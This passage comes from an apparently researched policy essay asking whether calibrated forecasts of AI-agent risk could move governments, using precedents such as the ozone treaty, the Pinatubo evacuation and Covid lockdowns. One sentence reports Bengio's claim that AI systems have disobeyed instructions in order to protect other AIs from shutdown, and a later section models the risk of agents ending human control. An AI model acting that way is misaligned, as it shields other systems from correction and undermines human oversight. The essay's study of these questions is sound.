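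This trade-off would be extreme for an AI predictor. If officials can't edit its answers, they can't weaken them, but governments won't have endorsed the answers either. As a compromise, governments could negotiate the questions, the dataset and the rules for publication in advance and agree not to edit the answers, which would mean endorsing the procedure before they knew whether they would like the result.

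Even under that arrangement, governments could obstruct the adviser. A government that cannot change an adviser's conclusions may still be able to delay them until after the decision. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three main reports in time for a formal review of climate progress in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to be published after the review. The delegates also failed to agree on a budget.

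One of the futures that Buck and colleagues imagine resembles the forecasting reply. In it, people regard AI summaries of climate science as more complete and less biased than human ones. Groups with an agenda respond by using AI to produce "shadow versions" of the IPCC's reports from the same literature, and readers choose the version that suits them. Something similar could easily happen to forecasts about AI agents. If LawZero's predictor gave a 30% risk, an agent developer could publish its own predictor, which gave 1%. Officials could compare the two systems' records on questions with known answers, but as critics of AI risk forecasts point out, accuracy on those questions may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophes.

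### Did the warnings fail?

It is easy to argue that climate policy has failed. Scientists gave governments a sound estimate in 1979, yet annual emissions are far higher than they were in 1990, and the world can no longer meet the 1.5°C limit without first overshooting it. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, an author of UNEP's 2026 report, as saying that "we've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions".

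Others look at how much more warming there might have been. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected warming of 3°C to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies. It gives the agreement much of the credit for the lower projections and the growth of renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

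Cheap solar power is the strongest evidence for this view. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total number made, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). That fall depended on someone buying the early, expensive panels. From 2000, Germany created large-scale demand for them by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese factories expanded to meet it. According to UNEP, the spread of solar and wind power has continually outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015.

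The warnings explain only part of the progress, because Germany and China also wanted new industries and less dependence on imported fuel. Some accounts exaggerate the progress by measuring it from RCP8.5, a scenario that many researchers treated as the likely result of doing nothing. According to the Asterisk essay, RCP8.5 assumed a sixfold rise in coal use per person by 2100. That future was never likely, so policies shouldn't be credited with preventing it. UNEP's 2015 estimate is a safer starting point, and measured from there the improvement is between 0.2°C and 0.7°C.

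Governments did respond to warnings about climate change, but much of the progress came from making alternatives to fossil fuels cheap, and rather little from banning fossil fuels. This history gives limited support to the hope that a forecast alone would persuade states to restrict AI agents. It better fits Bengio's hope that a safe alternative to agents would make regulation easier.

Scientists' forecasts of warming were good, but forecasts of solar power's cost and growth were far too pessimistic. If officials in 1990 had known how cheap solar panels would become, they might have spent more on them sooner. Similarly, a predictor might do more for policy by correcting exaggerated estimates of the cost of restricting AI agents than by refining estimates of the danger.

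### What carries over to AI

AI changes within months, much faster than the climate, so an assessment that takes eight years, as the IPCC's last one did, would be useless. A predictor could update its forecasts in a day, but legislatures would still need years to act on them.

A danger that arrives sooner, however, gives governments more reason to act. At the same 4% discount rate, $100 of damage counts as $82 today if it is five years away and $14 if it is 50 years away. Ministers who believed that catastrophe was five years away would be protecting themselves and their own voters, so they would largely lose the usual excuse for delay. But they would first have to believe the danger was that close, and timing is among the things AI forecasters disagree about most.

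Almost every country and household adds to emissions, but a small number of companies, mostly in the US and China, build the most capable AI agents. A large state that restricted its own developers would remove a big part of the danger to its own people, so it would keep much more of the benefit than the country with a 3% share of climate damage. But a single developer outside the agreement could be enough to cause the catastrophe, while a country that ignores a climate treaty adds only its own share of the warming.

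Restricting agents would probably be cheaper than replacing the world's energy system, at least at first. According to the Asterisk essay, fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87%. The essay argues that diplomats went wrong by copying the ozone treaty, which covered relatively small amounts of chemicals that industry could often replace easily. A ban on agents more capable than today's would be closer to the ozone case in one respect, because nobody depends on them yet. But states would give up enormous expected profits and possibly a military advantage. Restriction would also become more expensive every year as companies reorganized their work around agents.

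Climate change and AI may differ most in how much a partial response helps. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level raises peak warming by around 0.1°C, so a country that cuts its emissions prevents some lasting harm even if others do nothing. Yudkowsky's argument implies that stopping most AI builders helps little if one of the others ends human control.

Some simple arithmetic shows when he would be right. Suppose each builder of powerful agents has a 3% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is then

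risk = 1 − 0.97^(builders × years).

| | 10 builders | 5 builders | 1 builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over 1 year | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| Risk over 10 years | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Halving the number of builders removes nearly half the risk in the first year but less than a fifth of it over a decade. The main benefit is extra time, since five builders take 20 years to create the risk that ten create in 10. That time is valuable if researchers use it to learn how to control agents, or if governments use it to agree on stricter limits. Otherwise, the restriction mostly postpones the catastrophe. The benefit would be smaller still if the remaining builders took over the others' customers and grew more reckless.

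Governments could also let all ten builders continue and make each of them safer. If mandatory precautions cut each builder's annual risk from 3% to 0.3%, the risk over ten years would fall from 95% to 26%, the same as if nine of the ten had shut down. A rule well short of a ban could therefore do much good if it applied to every builder and actually removed nine-tenths of the danger.

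## Other warnings that governments heeded or ignored

Governments agreed to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals 13 years after two scientists first described the danger. They have moved far more slowly on climate change. The science was still incomplete when they signed the ozone treaty, so greater certainty cannot fully explain why they acted faster on ozone.

### Ozone

Manufacturers used CFCs as coolants in refrigerators and as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Scientists had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. But nobody had observed CFCs destroying the ozone layer, and an executive at DuPont, the largest producer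 of CFCs, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative".

Many Americans acted on the warning anyway. The law professor Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that consumers soon cut their demand for spray cans by more than half. He says they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. In 1978 the US banned CFCs in most spray cans.

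European governments had access to the same science and did little. CFC exports were important to Britain, and Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer, had a strong influence on the British government. Even members of the US delegation to international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known what they had since learned. When the US warned in 1985 that the ozone layer might collapse suddenly, European leaders accused it of "scare-mongering".

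That same year, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. DuPont was making progress on safe substitutes, and in 1986 it endorsed international limits on CFCs. It may well have expected to profit, since a treaty would create a worldwide market for the substitutes, which American companies were ahead in developing. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. A NASA panel did not report until 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

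Sunstein thinks the US supported the treaty mainly because Americans stood to gain far more than they would pay. He compares it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, using estimates that influenced officials at the time. The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
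| US follows Montreal alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |
| US follows Kyoto alone | $0 | $325 billion | 0 cents |

The estimated benefits of the ozone treaty rest on the Environmental Protection Agency's forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, which nobody could make with much confidence. But even if the agency had exaggerated the benefits tenfold, the treaty would still have returned $17 for every dollar spent. The US did not need an accurate forecast, because the treaty was worth its cost on almost any estimate.

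Other countries still needed to join. The agency expected the world to lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if the US acted alone and 1.9% under the treaty. For 2100 it expected losses of 50%, 49% and 1.2% in the same three cases, so acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage.

Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and did not want to give up cheap refrigerators. The treaty gave them an extra ten years, set up a fund to help them that started at $400 million, and threatened trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries could afford such payments largely because substitutes made it cheap to stop using CFCs.

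### Two volcanoes

Evacuating a town protects a government's own citizens and requires no treaty, but officials can still fail to do it. In August 1985, instruments on Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, recorded 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, the national geological institute said that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. In October the institute published a map showing that an eruption would bury the town of Armero in mud. It put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if the volcano erupted.

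A mayor could easily have been unsure what the 25% figure meant. It could have meant that one in four such series of earthquakes leads to a large eruption, in which case Armero had roughly a one in four chance of destruction. But it could also have meant that such earthquakes come before a quarter of large eruptions, which would have been little help in judging the danger to the town.

The Colombian Congress criticized the geologists and the civil defense agency for efforts that might scare the public. Local officials also feared a panic, though the National Research Council found no evidence that the warnings had caused one. A mudflow in 1845 killed 1,000 people and crossed the land where Armero later stood, but nobody alive remembered it. A civil defense booklet from 1985 described about a dozen hazards but left out volcanoes.

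On November 13, 1985, ash from the Nevado del Ruiz volcano began to fall. An emergency committee met at five that afternoon and asked the police to prepare for mudflows, but during the meeting the Red Cross reported that conditions had returned to normal. The volcano erupted that night, and the disaster killed more than 25,000 people, according to the science magazine Eos. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) blames "cumulative human error" rather than technological failure.

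Officials in the Philippines did much better six years later. Mount Pinatubo, which had been quiet for 500 years, began to produce small steam explosions in early April 1991, about ten weeks before its main eruption. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues describe in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* how Philippine and American scientists used a map of the volcano's worst past eruptions and a simple five-level alert scale. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 meant within 24 hours. The scientists also showed officials a video of what mudflows and avalanches of hot ash do to people and towns. The French volcanologists Maurice and Katia Krafft had made it after the disaster at Armero.

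About a million people lived around Pinatubo when it erupted on June 15. About 250 died in the eruption and 100 or so more in later mudflows, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *FIRE and MUD*. The agency's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that the forecasts saved 5,000 to 20,000 lives and at least $250 million in property, at a total cost of about $56 million. The agency was judging its own work, but many more people would surely have died without the evacuations.

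The scientists at Pinatubo could not be sure how large the eruption would be. If it had been far smaller, officials would have moved tens of thousands of people for little reason. The alert levels made this risk easier to accept because officials could first clear a small area and then widen it as the evidence grew stronger. Officials at Armero had a hazard map that covered the whole disaster, but they had no agreed signal for evacuating.

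Even at Pinatubo, the warnings did not reach many people. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 people for *People's Response to Eruption Warning* and found that 71% had received a warning. The rest learned of the danger when they saw the first large explosions on June 12. For *Responses of Pampanga Households to Lahar Warnings*, Cola surveyed 143 families in two villages in the path of later mudflows. Of the 119 families that received warnings, 111 left home at least once, but false alarms made people more skeptical.

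### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In late 2021 the US and British governments began warning their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They shared secret intelligence and published some of it, and anyone could see satellite pictures of the troops at the border. Yet many allies did not believe a full invasion was likely.

*Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken et al., 2025) reports interviews with 44 senior officials from five countries and NATO headquarters, and classifies 22 NATO members by whether their governments expected a full Russian invasion of Ukraine and how they responded. Ten thought an invasion likely, and eight of those gave Ukraine military support before it began. The other twelve relied on diplomacy and threats of sanctions, although the Netherlands announced a little military support in the last few days before the invasion.

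This suggests that belief mattered a good deal, but countries such as Poland and Estonia were also close to Russia and had other reasons to help arm Ukraine. Norway and Romania believed the warning but sent no military support because they feared provoking Russia. NATO needed the consent of every member, so members that doubted the warning could hold back joint preparations even though NATO's permanent staff took the threat seriously.

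One reason for the doubt was that American and British intelligence had been wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In her preface to the study by Sweijs and colleagues, the historian Beatrice Heuser finds it remarkable that officials still held this mistake against the two countries' intelligence almost two decades later, on quite a different question. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a good forecasting record may not carry over to a new subject, but distrust after a bad forecast seems to spread easily. Governments could therefore stop trusting an AI predictor's warnings about agents because of one famous mistake about something else.

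Many officials also assumed that Vladimir Putin reasoned as they did. The head of France's armed forces later said that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost". They were right, but the cost did not stop Putin. German officials had long believed that trade would restrain Russia, so accepting the warning would have meant admitting that this policy had failed. Even Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, doubted that Russia would invade and complained that talk of war was causing panic in the markets.

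American officials also got some details of Russia's invasion of Ukraine wrong. They mentioned dates on which no attack came, and they expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly. A government that trusted only forecasters with spotless records would have rejected their warning, even though it was right about the main question of whether Russia would invade.

### Swine flu and Covid-19

A government can also act quickly on a warning that proves wrong. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus resembling the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Health officials told the White House there was a strong possibility of widespread infection the following winter, but did not give a probability. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

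Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the decision for the government in 1978, highlighted a question from Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the vaccine advisory committee. He asked what new evidence should make the government move from storing the vaccine to injecting it. His colleagues never settled on an answer, and the government began mass vaccination in October although no pandemic had appeared. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials halted the program because about one extra person in 100,000 was developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

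The swine flu warning had most of what makes a warning persuasive. People could easily imagine a repeat of 1918, the vaccine was cheap, and the US could act alone. None of this made the warning correct. A calibrated forecast might have helped, because it could have justified making the vaccine and then waiting. A probability of 5%, for example, is high enough to justify preparing but low enough that plans should stay easy to change.

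Many governments were poorly prepared for Covid-19, despite years of warnings and pandemic rehearsals. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. Many countries still ran short of masks and tests within weeks of the first cases.

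Warnings without a date are easy to put off. Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. The chance that one starts during a politician's four-year term is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%.

There is therefore a 92% chance that voters will see no benefit from the politician's spending on masks before the next election, even if the spending is well worth it over several decades.

Once people were dying of Covid-19, governments took measures that few of their pandemic plans had considered. On March 16, 2020, researchers at Imperial College London forecast that about 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the US would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. By early April about half the world's population was under similar orders or advice.

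This is probably the best precedent for the forecasting reply, because a conditional forecast came just before a government accepted enormous costs. But Italy had imposed a national lockdown a week before the researchers published, and television was already showing its overcrowded hospitals. The forecast may have brought British restrictions forward by some days, but the same forecast in January probably would not have led the government to close schools and shops.

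The forecast was that 510,000 people would die in Britain if the country took no precautions. Some critics later called it alarmist because fewer people died, without accounting for the precautions Britain took.

### Why successful warnings are hard to recognize

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would confuse 2000 with 1900. Anyone could test this by setting a computer's clock forward. Governments and companies repaired their systems, which by common estimates cost around $300 billion worldwide. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated.

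The skeptics reasonably pointed out that Italy and some other countries had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. They could also point to mistakes that had slipped through, such as one in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test. Both sides may be partly right, since the fault was real and some of the money was probably wasted.

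The ozone treaty has met with similar doubts. More than ten years after governments signed it, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* rejected the view that the treaty had averted a crisis and called it "a cautionary tale". The institute campaigns against regulation, but this argument is easier to make when a precaution has worked well.

This also distorts the historical record. Imagine 100 correct warnings, of which governments heed 60 and ignore 40. All 40 ignored warnings are followed by disasters that historians write about. The 60 heeded warnings prevent disasters, and people remember only six of them. Someone who studies the 46 remembered cases will conclude that governments heed 13% of correct warnings, when the true figure is 60%.

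After a disaster, investigators search for people who predicted it, but they rarely count the equally confident people who predicted disasters that never came. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto discuss this problem in *Warning about War* (2020). They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, so its success depends on the evidence and on whether officials trust the person giving it and are ready to listen. They also caution that warnings often look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Investigators should begin by asking whether decision-makers should have been surprised, which is the question in the subtitle of *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020).

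The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, reviews early warnings about hazards such as asbestos. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The first volume mostly covers hazards that had already turned out to be real, so it can't be used to estimate how often early warnings are right. For the second volume, researchers examined 88 supposed false alarms and concluded that only four, including the 1976 swine flu program, were really false alarms. The 88 cases probably still leave out false alarms that officials sensibly ignored, because people tend to complain about the ones that governments acted on.

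### What the heeded warnings had in common

The table compares the warnings by their circumstances when governments had to decide.

| Warning | How sure was it? | Who gave it? | Was harm visible? | Cost of acting | Was there a substitute or ready remedy? | Did other states have to act? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays, 1978 | Theory with some support | Academic chemists | No | Very low | Yes | No | Heeded in the US |
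| CFCs, 1987 | Strong evidence, cause of hole unconfirmed | International science panels | Yes | Low | Nearly ready | Yes | Heeded |
| Nevado del Ruiz | Perhaps 25% | State geologists | Only a small eruption | Moderate | Evacuation | No | Mostly ignored |
| Pinatubo | Rising over ten weeks | Philippine and US scientists | Yes | Moderate | Evacuation | No | Heeded |
| Ukraine | High by early 2022 | US and British governments | Troops, but no invasion | High, with fear of escalation | No | Yes | Allies divided |
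| Swine flu, 1976 | Low | US health officials | One death | Low | Vaccine | No | Heeded, wrongly |
| Pandemics, before 2020 | High, but no date | Health experts | No | Moderate | Stockpiles and plans | Partly | Mostly ignored |
| Covid-19, March 2020 | High | Epidemiologists | Yes | Very high | No | No | Heeded |
| Year 2000 | High | Programmers | In tests | High | Repaired software | Mostly no | Heeded |

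The certainty of a warning does not reliably predict how governments respond. The US banned CFC sprays because of a theory that scientists had not yet confirmed in the ozone layer, while several governments doubted strong evidence that Russia would invade Ukraine. Who gave the warning does not explain much either, since government scientists issued the warnings at both volcanoes.

Visible harm seems to matter more. In most of the cases where governments acted, people had seen the danger begin or could produce it in a test. The ban on CFC sprays is the main exception, and it cost almost nothing. Officials also knew what to do, such as evacuate the area, use a different chemical or repair a program. The people who paid for the precaution usually expected it to protect them. Even the year 2000 repairs, which were expensive, fit this pattern, because a bank that fixed its computers protected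 its own business.

Governments may fail to act even when these conditions are met. Armero's officials could have saved their own town's residents by moving them to higher ground, and had a map showing the need to do so, but they did not evacuate the town. The pattern is also uncertain, because six yes-or-no questions can produce 64 combinations of answers, and nine famous cases are too few to show which conditions matter most.

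AI agents meet only some of these conditions. The danger is visible in experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. Such experiments are a little like setting a computer's clock forward to test for date errors, because they can reveal a fault before it causes a disaster. But a program that mishandles a date in a test will do the same in an office, whereas people still dispute how well an agent's behavior in an experiment predicts what a more capable one would do outside it.

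Restricting AI agents would cost far more than replacing CFCs did, and developers would lose profits even if the restriction also made them safer. Governments also have no alert levels for AI as clear as those used for Pinatubo. A predictor could help to create them by estimating which test results should lead to which restrictions. Officials could then agree on the steps before any dispute about whether to take them, which is roughly what Alexander wanted for swine flu.

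Capable agents have no full substitute yet. Bengio, who hopes to build a safe one, says his approach can reuse most of today's methods and would not take a decade to develop. The ozone case suggests that a substitute can change politics before it is ready for sale, since DuPont supported limits on CFCs while it was still developing a replacement. But DuPont expected to sell that replacement. If only Bengio's organization, LawZero, had a safe design, the companies selling agents would have much less reason to welcome restrictions.

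Other states would also have to restrict agents, and the ozone treaty is a less useful precedent for persuading them. Its fund began with $400 million for countries that wanted affordable refrigerators. The countries that would have to give up powerful AI agents include some of the world's richest, and they expect those agents to bring them wealth and military strength.

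## Experiments on how officials use evidence

Historical cases rarely show how much a warning changed what officials did, because so much else was happening at the time. Researchers can measure the effect of evidence by giving it to randomly chosen officials and comparing them with the rest.

### Mayors who heard about tax letters

The most encouraging evidence that trustworthy forecasts could persuade governments comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about studies in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised payments. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked municipal officials whether their town was sending such letters. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited,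 32% were. Attending the talk raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

Only 38% of the invited mayors went, and those who did may have cared more about tax collection to begin with. The fair comparison is between all the mayors who got an invitation and all those who did not, which researchers then scale up:

effect of attending = effect of the invitation ÷ share who attended.

If attending added 10 points, the invitation itself added just under four (0.38 × 10 = 3.8).

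Hjort and colleagues are cautious about what caused the change, because some mayors may have just learned that the letters existed, and others might have followed any recommendation from the same people, whether or not research supported it. The talk took place at the convention of a municipal association that mayors already trusted, and the letters were cheap and simple to send.

In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores, and some then saw the result of a real study. On average, they gave up about $36 worth of tickets in a prize draw to see it. They valued large studies more than small ones, and large studies changed their estimates more, but they did not care whether a study came from a rich or poor country. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

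Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials also preferred large studies, but wanted them to come from places like their own. They had no preference for experiments over weaker kinds of research. A forecast of catastrophe from AI agents would give such officials little basis for judging it, since it has no sample size and no results from a similar district.

### How far officials move

One way to measure the influence of evidence is to ask what share of the distance toward it someone moves:

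k = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (evidence − old estimate).

Someone who ignores the evidence has a k of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a k of 1.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured k for 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The respondents estimated how much a program would raise school enrollment, saw hypothetical results that were better or worse than they expected, and estimated again. Their k was about 0.17 higher after good news than after bad. Among answers with a k between 0 and 1, the gap was smaller and statistically unclear.

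The respondents also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical respondent would expect an effect about 9% larger than an ideal reasoner would, and would be too sure of it. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programs. But people did take some account of uncertainty. When they helped decide how to spend real money, they gave 8.4 percentage points less of it to cash transfers if the results were imprecise.

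In this experiment, good news meant that a program worked. Officials who hope that AI agents will bring growth might similarly accept a reassuring forecast more readily than an alarming one, though nobody has tested this.

Even a low k could be enough for the forecasting reply. Suppose an official thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, reads a forecast of 30% and has a k of only 0.2. The official's new estimate is

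0.1% + 0.2 × (30% − 0.1%) ≈ 6%,

which is enough for anyone who would act at 5%. An official can therefore distrust a predictor quite heavily and still change sides because of it. The people it cannot reach are those with a k of 0, like the quarter of Brazilian officials who did not move.

### When the evidence touches ideology

In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councilors in Denmark, and 954 took part in a survey. Some saw a table with the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and had to say which school did better. They needed a little arithmetic to see that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councilors answered correctly, whatever their politics.

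The researchers gave other councilors the same numbers but called one school public and the other private. Danish politicians disagree strongly about private companies providing public services, and their views now affected how they read the table. Across this test and a similar one about road maintenance, councilors whose views fit the correct answer chose it 84% to 98% of the time, while those whose views it contradicted most chose it only 38% to 61% of the time. Members of the public showed a similar bias.

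Giving councilors more evidence did not reduce the effect of ideology. In a third test, they compared public and private rehabilitation centers using one, three or five pieces of information, all of which supported the same answer. When the private center was better, the gap in accuracy between councilors who favored private provision and those who opposed it grew from 28 percentage points with one piece of information to 50 with five. Those in favor became more accurate, while the opponents hardly improved. The gap also grew when the public center was better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

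Christensen and Moynihan tried to reduce this bias by asking people to justify their reading of the data. This worked on the public, especially people interested in politics, but not on politicians. The researchers suspect that politicians are harder to correct because of their job rather than the kind of person who seeks it.

American experiments are more encouraging. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave state and local policymakers expert findings on three disputed policies. Some findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats, but policymakers moved toward them whether or not they suited their own party. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, by Daniel Bergan and three colleagues in Good Authority, describes a newer experiment with 232 local elected officials. Strong evidence raised their support for policies such as rent control and cash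 assistance by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Both experiments measured officials' stated views, not their later actions.

The results may differ because the Danish councilors had to work out the answer from invented figures, with nothing at stake, while the Americans read conclusions from real research. A table is probably easier to misread than a plain statement. If so, a forecast such as "30% without restrictions, 2% with them" has an advantage over a long report, at least until officials question where the numbers came from.

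### Cities that did not use their own results

Officials who believe a result may still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioral scientists. Each trial tested a new or revised message, usually a letter or email, such as a more simply worded notice about unpaid fines. The cities had helped design the trials, so they had little reason to dismiss the results as outside research. Two to six years later, they were using the messages they had tested in only 27% of cases.

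DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked 118 researchers and practitioners to predict how often cities would adopt the changes.

| Kind of trial | Adopted | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a harmful one | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, but possibly chance | 25% | 23% |
| Clearly positive effect | 30% | 47% |
| Changed a letter the city already sent | 67% | 41% |
| Introduced a new letter | 12% | 30% |

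Evidence seems to have made surprisingly little difference, but 73 trials are too few to be sure. The gap between the 33 clearly successful trials and the other 40 is about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10.5, so the true gap could be as large as 26 points. Nobody assigned the results at random, so the successful trials may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The difference in adoption between old and new letters is much too large to be chance. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a budget for it, so someone only has to change the wording, whereas somebody has to take on a new letter as part of their job. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom.

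For AI, this suggests attaching forecasts to procedures that governments already run. An agency that approves AI systems for hospitals could fairly easily add a limit on forecast risk to its checklist. If a government had to create the agency first, the task would be more like introducing the new letter, but on a vastly larger scale.

### Does it matter that the source is a machine?

In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing a mistake. Participants could earn money by choosing either the algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

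This is a problem for a predictor that has to earn trust in public. If it gives each of 144 events a 90% chance and is perfectly calibrated, about 14 of them will not happen. The press could report each of those as an embarrassing failure, even though the full set of forecasts shows that the predictor is well calibrated.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Governments get similar control over IPCC summaries by approving them, but a forecast of AI risk would lose its neutrality if officials adjusted it.

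Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore measured how far people moved toward advice, the same calculation as k. Ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had usually not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from the experiments that found aversion. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Of the groups studied, these professionals are the most similar to the officials who would receive a warning about AI agents.

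Civil servants may not care much whether a prediction comes from an algorithm or a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, so it may understate how much officials trust algorithms at other times.

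In experiments, conversations with AI have weakened firmly held beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Each then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that the researchers had told to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. In a 2025 follow-up with 955 people, Esther Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between participants told they were talking to an AI and those told they were talking to a human expert.

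This suggests that people changed their minds because of the arguments, not because they had any special trust in machines. But the model argued for conclusions that almost all experts accept and that many facts support, whereas a warning about AI agents would involve a claim that experts dispute. The researchers had also told the model to persuade people, and a disinterested predictor must not try to persuade.

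### Essays and conversations about AI risk

When Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin recalled an experiment, which he did not name, where people read different essays on the problem of controlling AI and all the essays were about equally persuasive. His description resembles Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), although Wiblin remembered a random sample from a couple of years earlier and Alexander used readers of his own blog.

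Alexander assigned more than 3,000 readers to one of five essays according to the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth was about something else. Concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the four essays on AI were more concerned afterward than readers of the fifth, with no significant differences among the four. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

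The half-point shift was small, and some of it may have been politeness toward a writer the readers liked. Nearly all of them had heard the arguments before, but familiarity does not seem to explain the small effect, since those who knew only a little about the subject moved by 0.8 points.

Short arguments may have even less effect. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, showed them one brief argument, and asked again. In the first of four surveys, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. Participants rated every argument between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was. The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates.

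That last result counts against the forecasting reply, which also depends on people deferring to an authority. However, the participants had no record by which to judge the experts. One of Alexander's readers complained that an outsider cannot tell whether a writer has picked only the important people who share the writer's view. A public record of forecasts would address that complaint, at least on questions with known answers.

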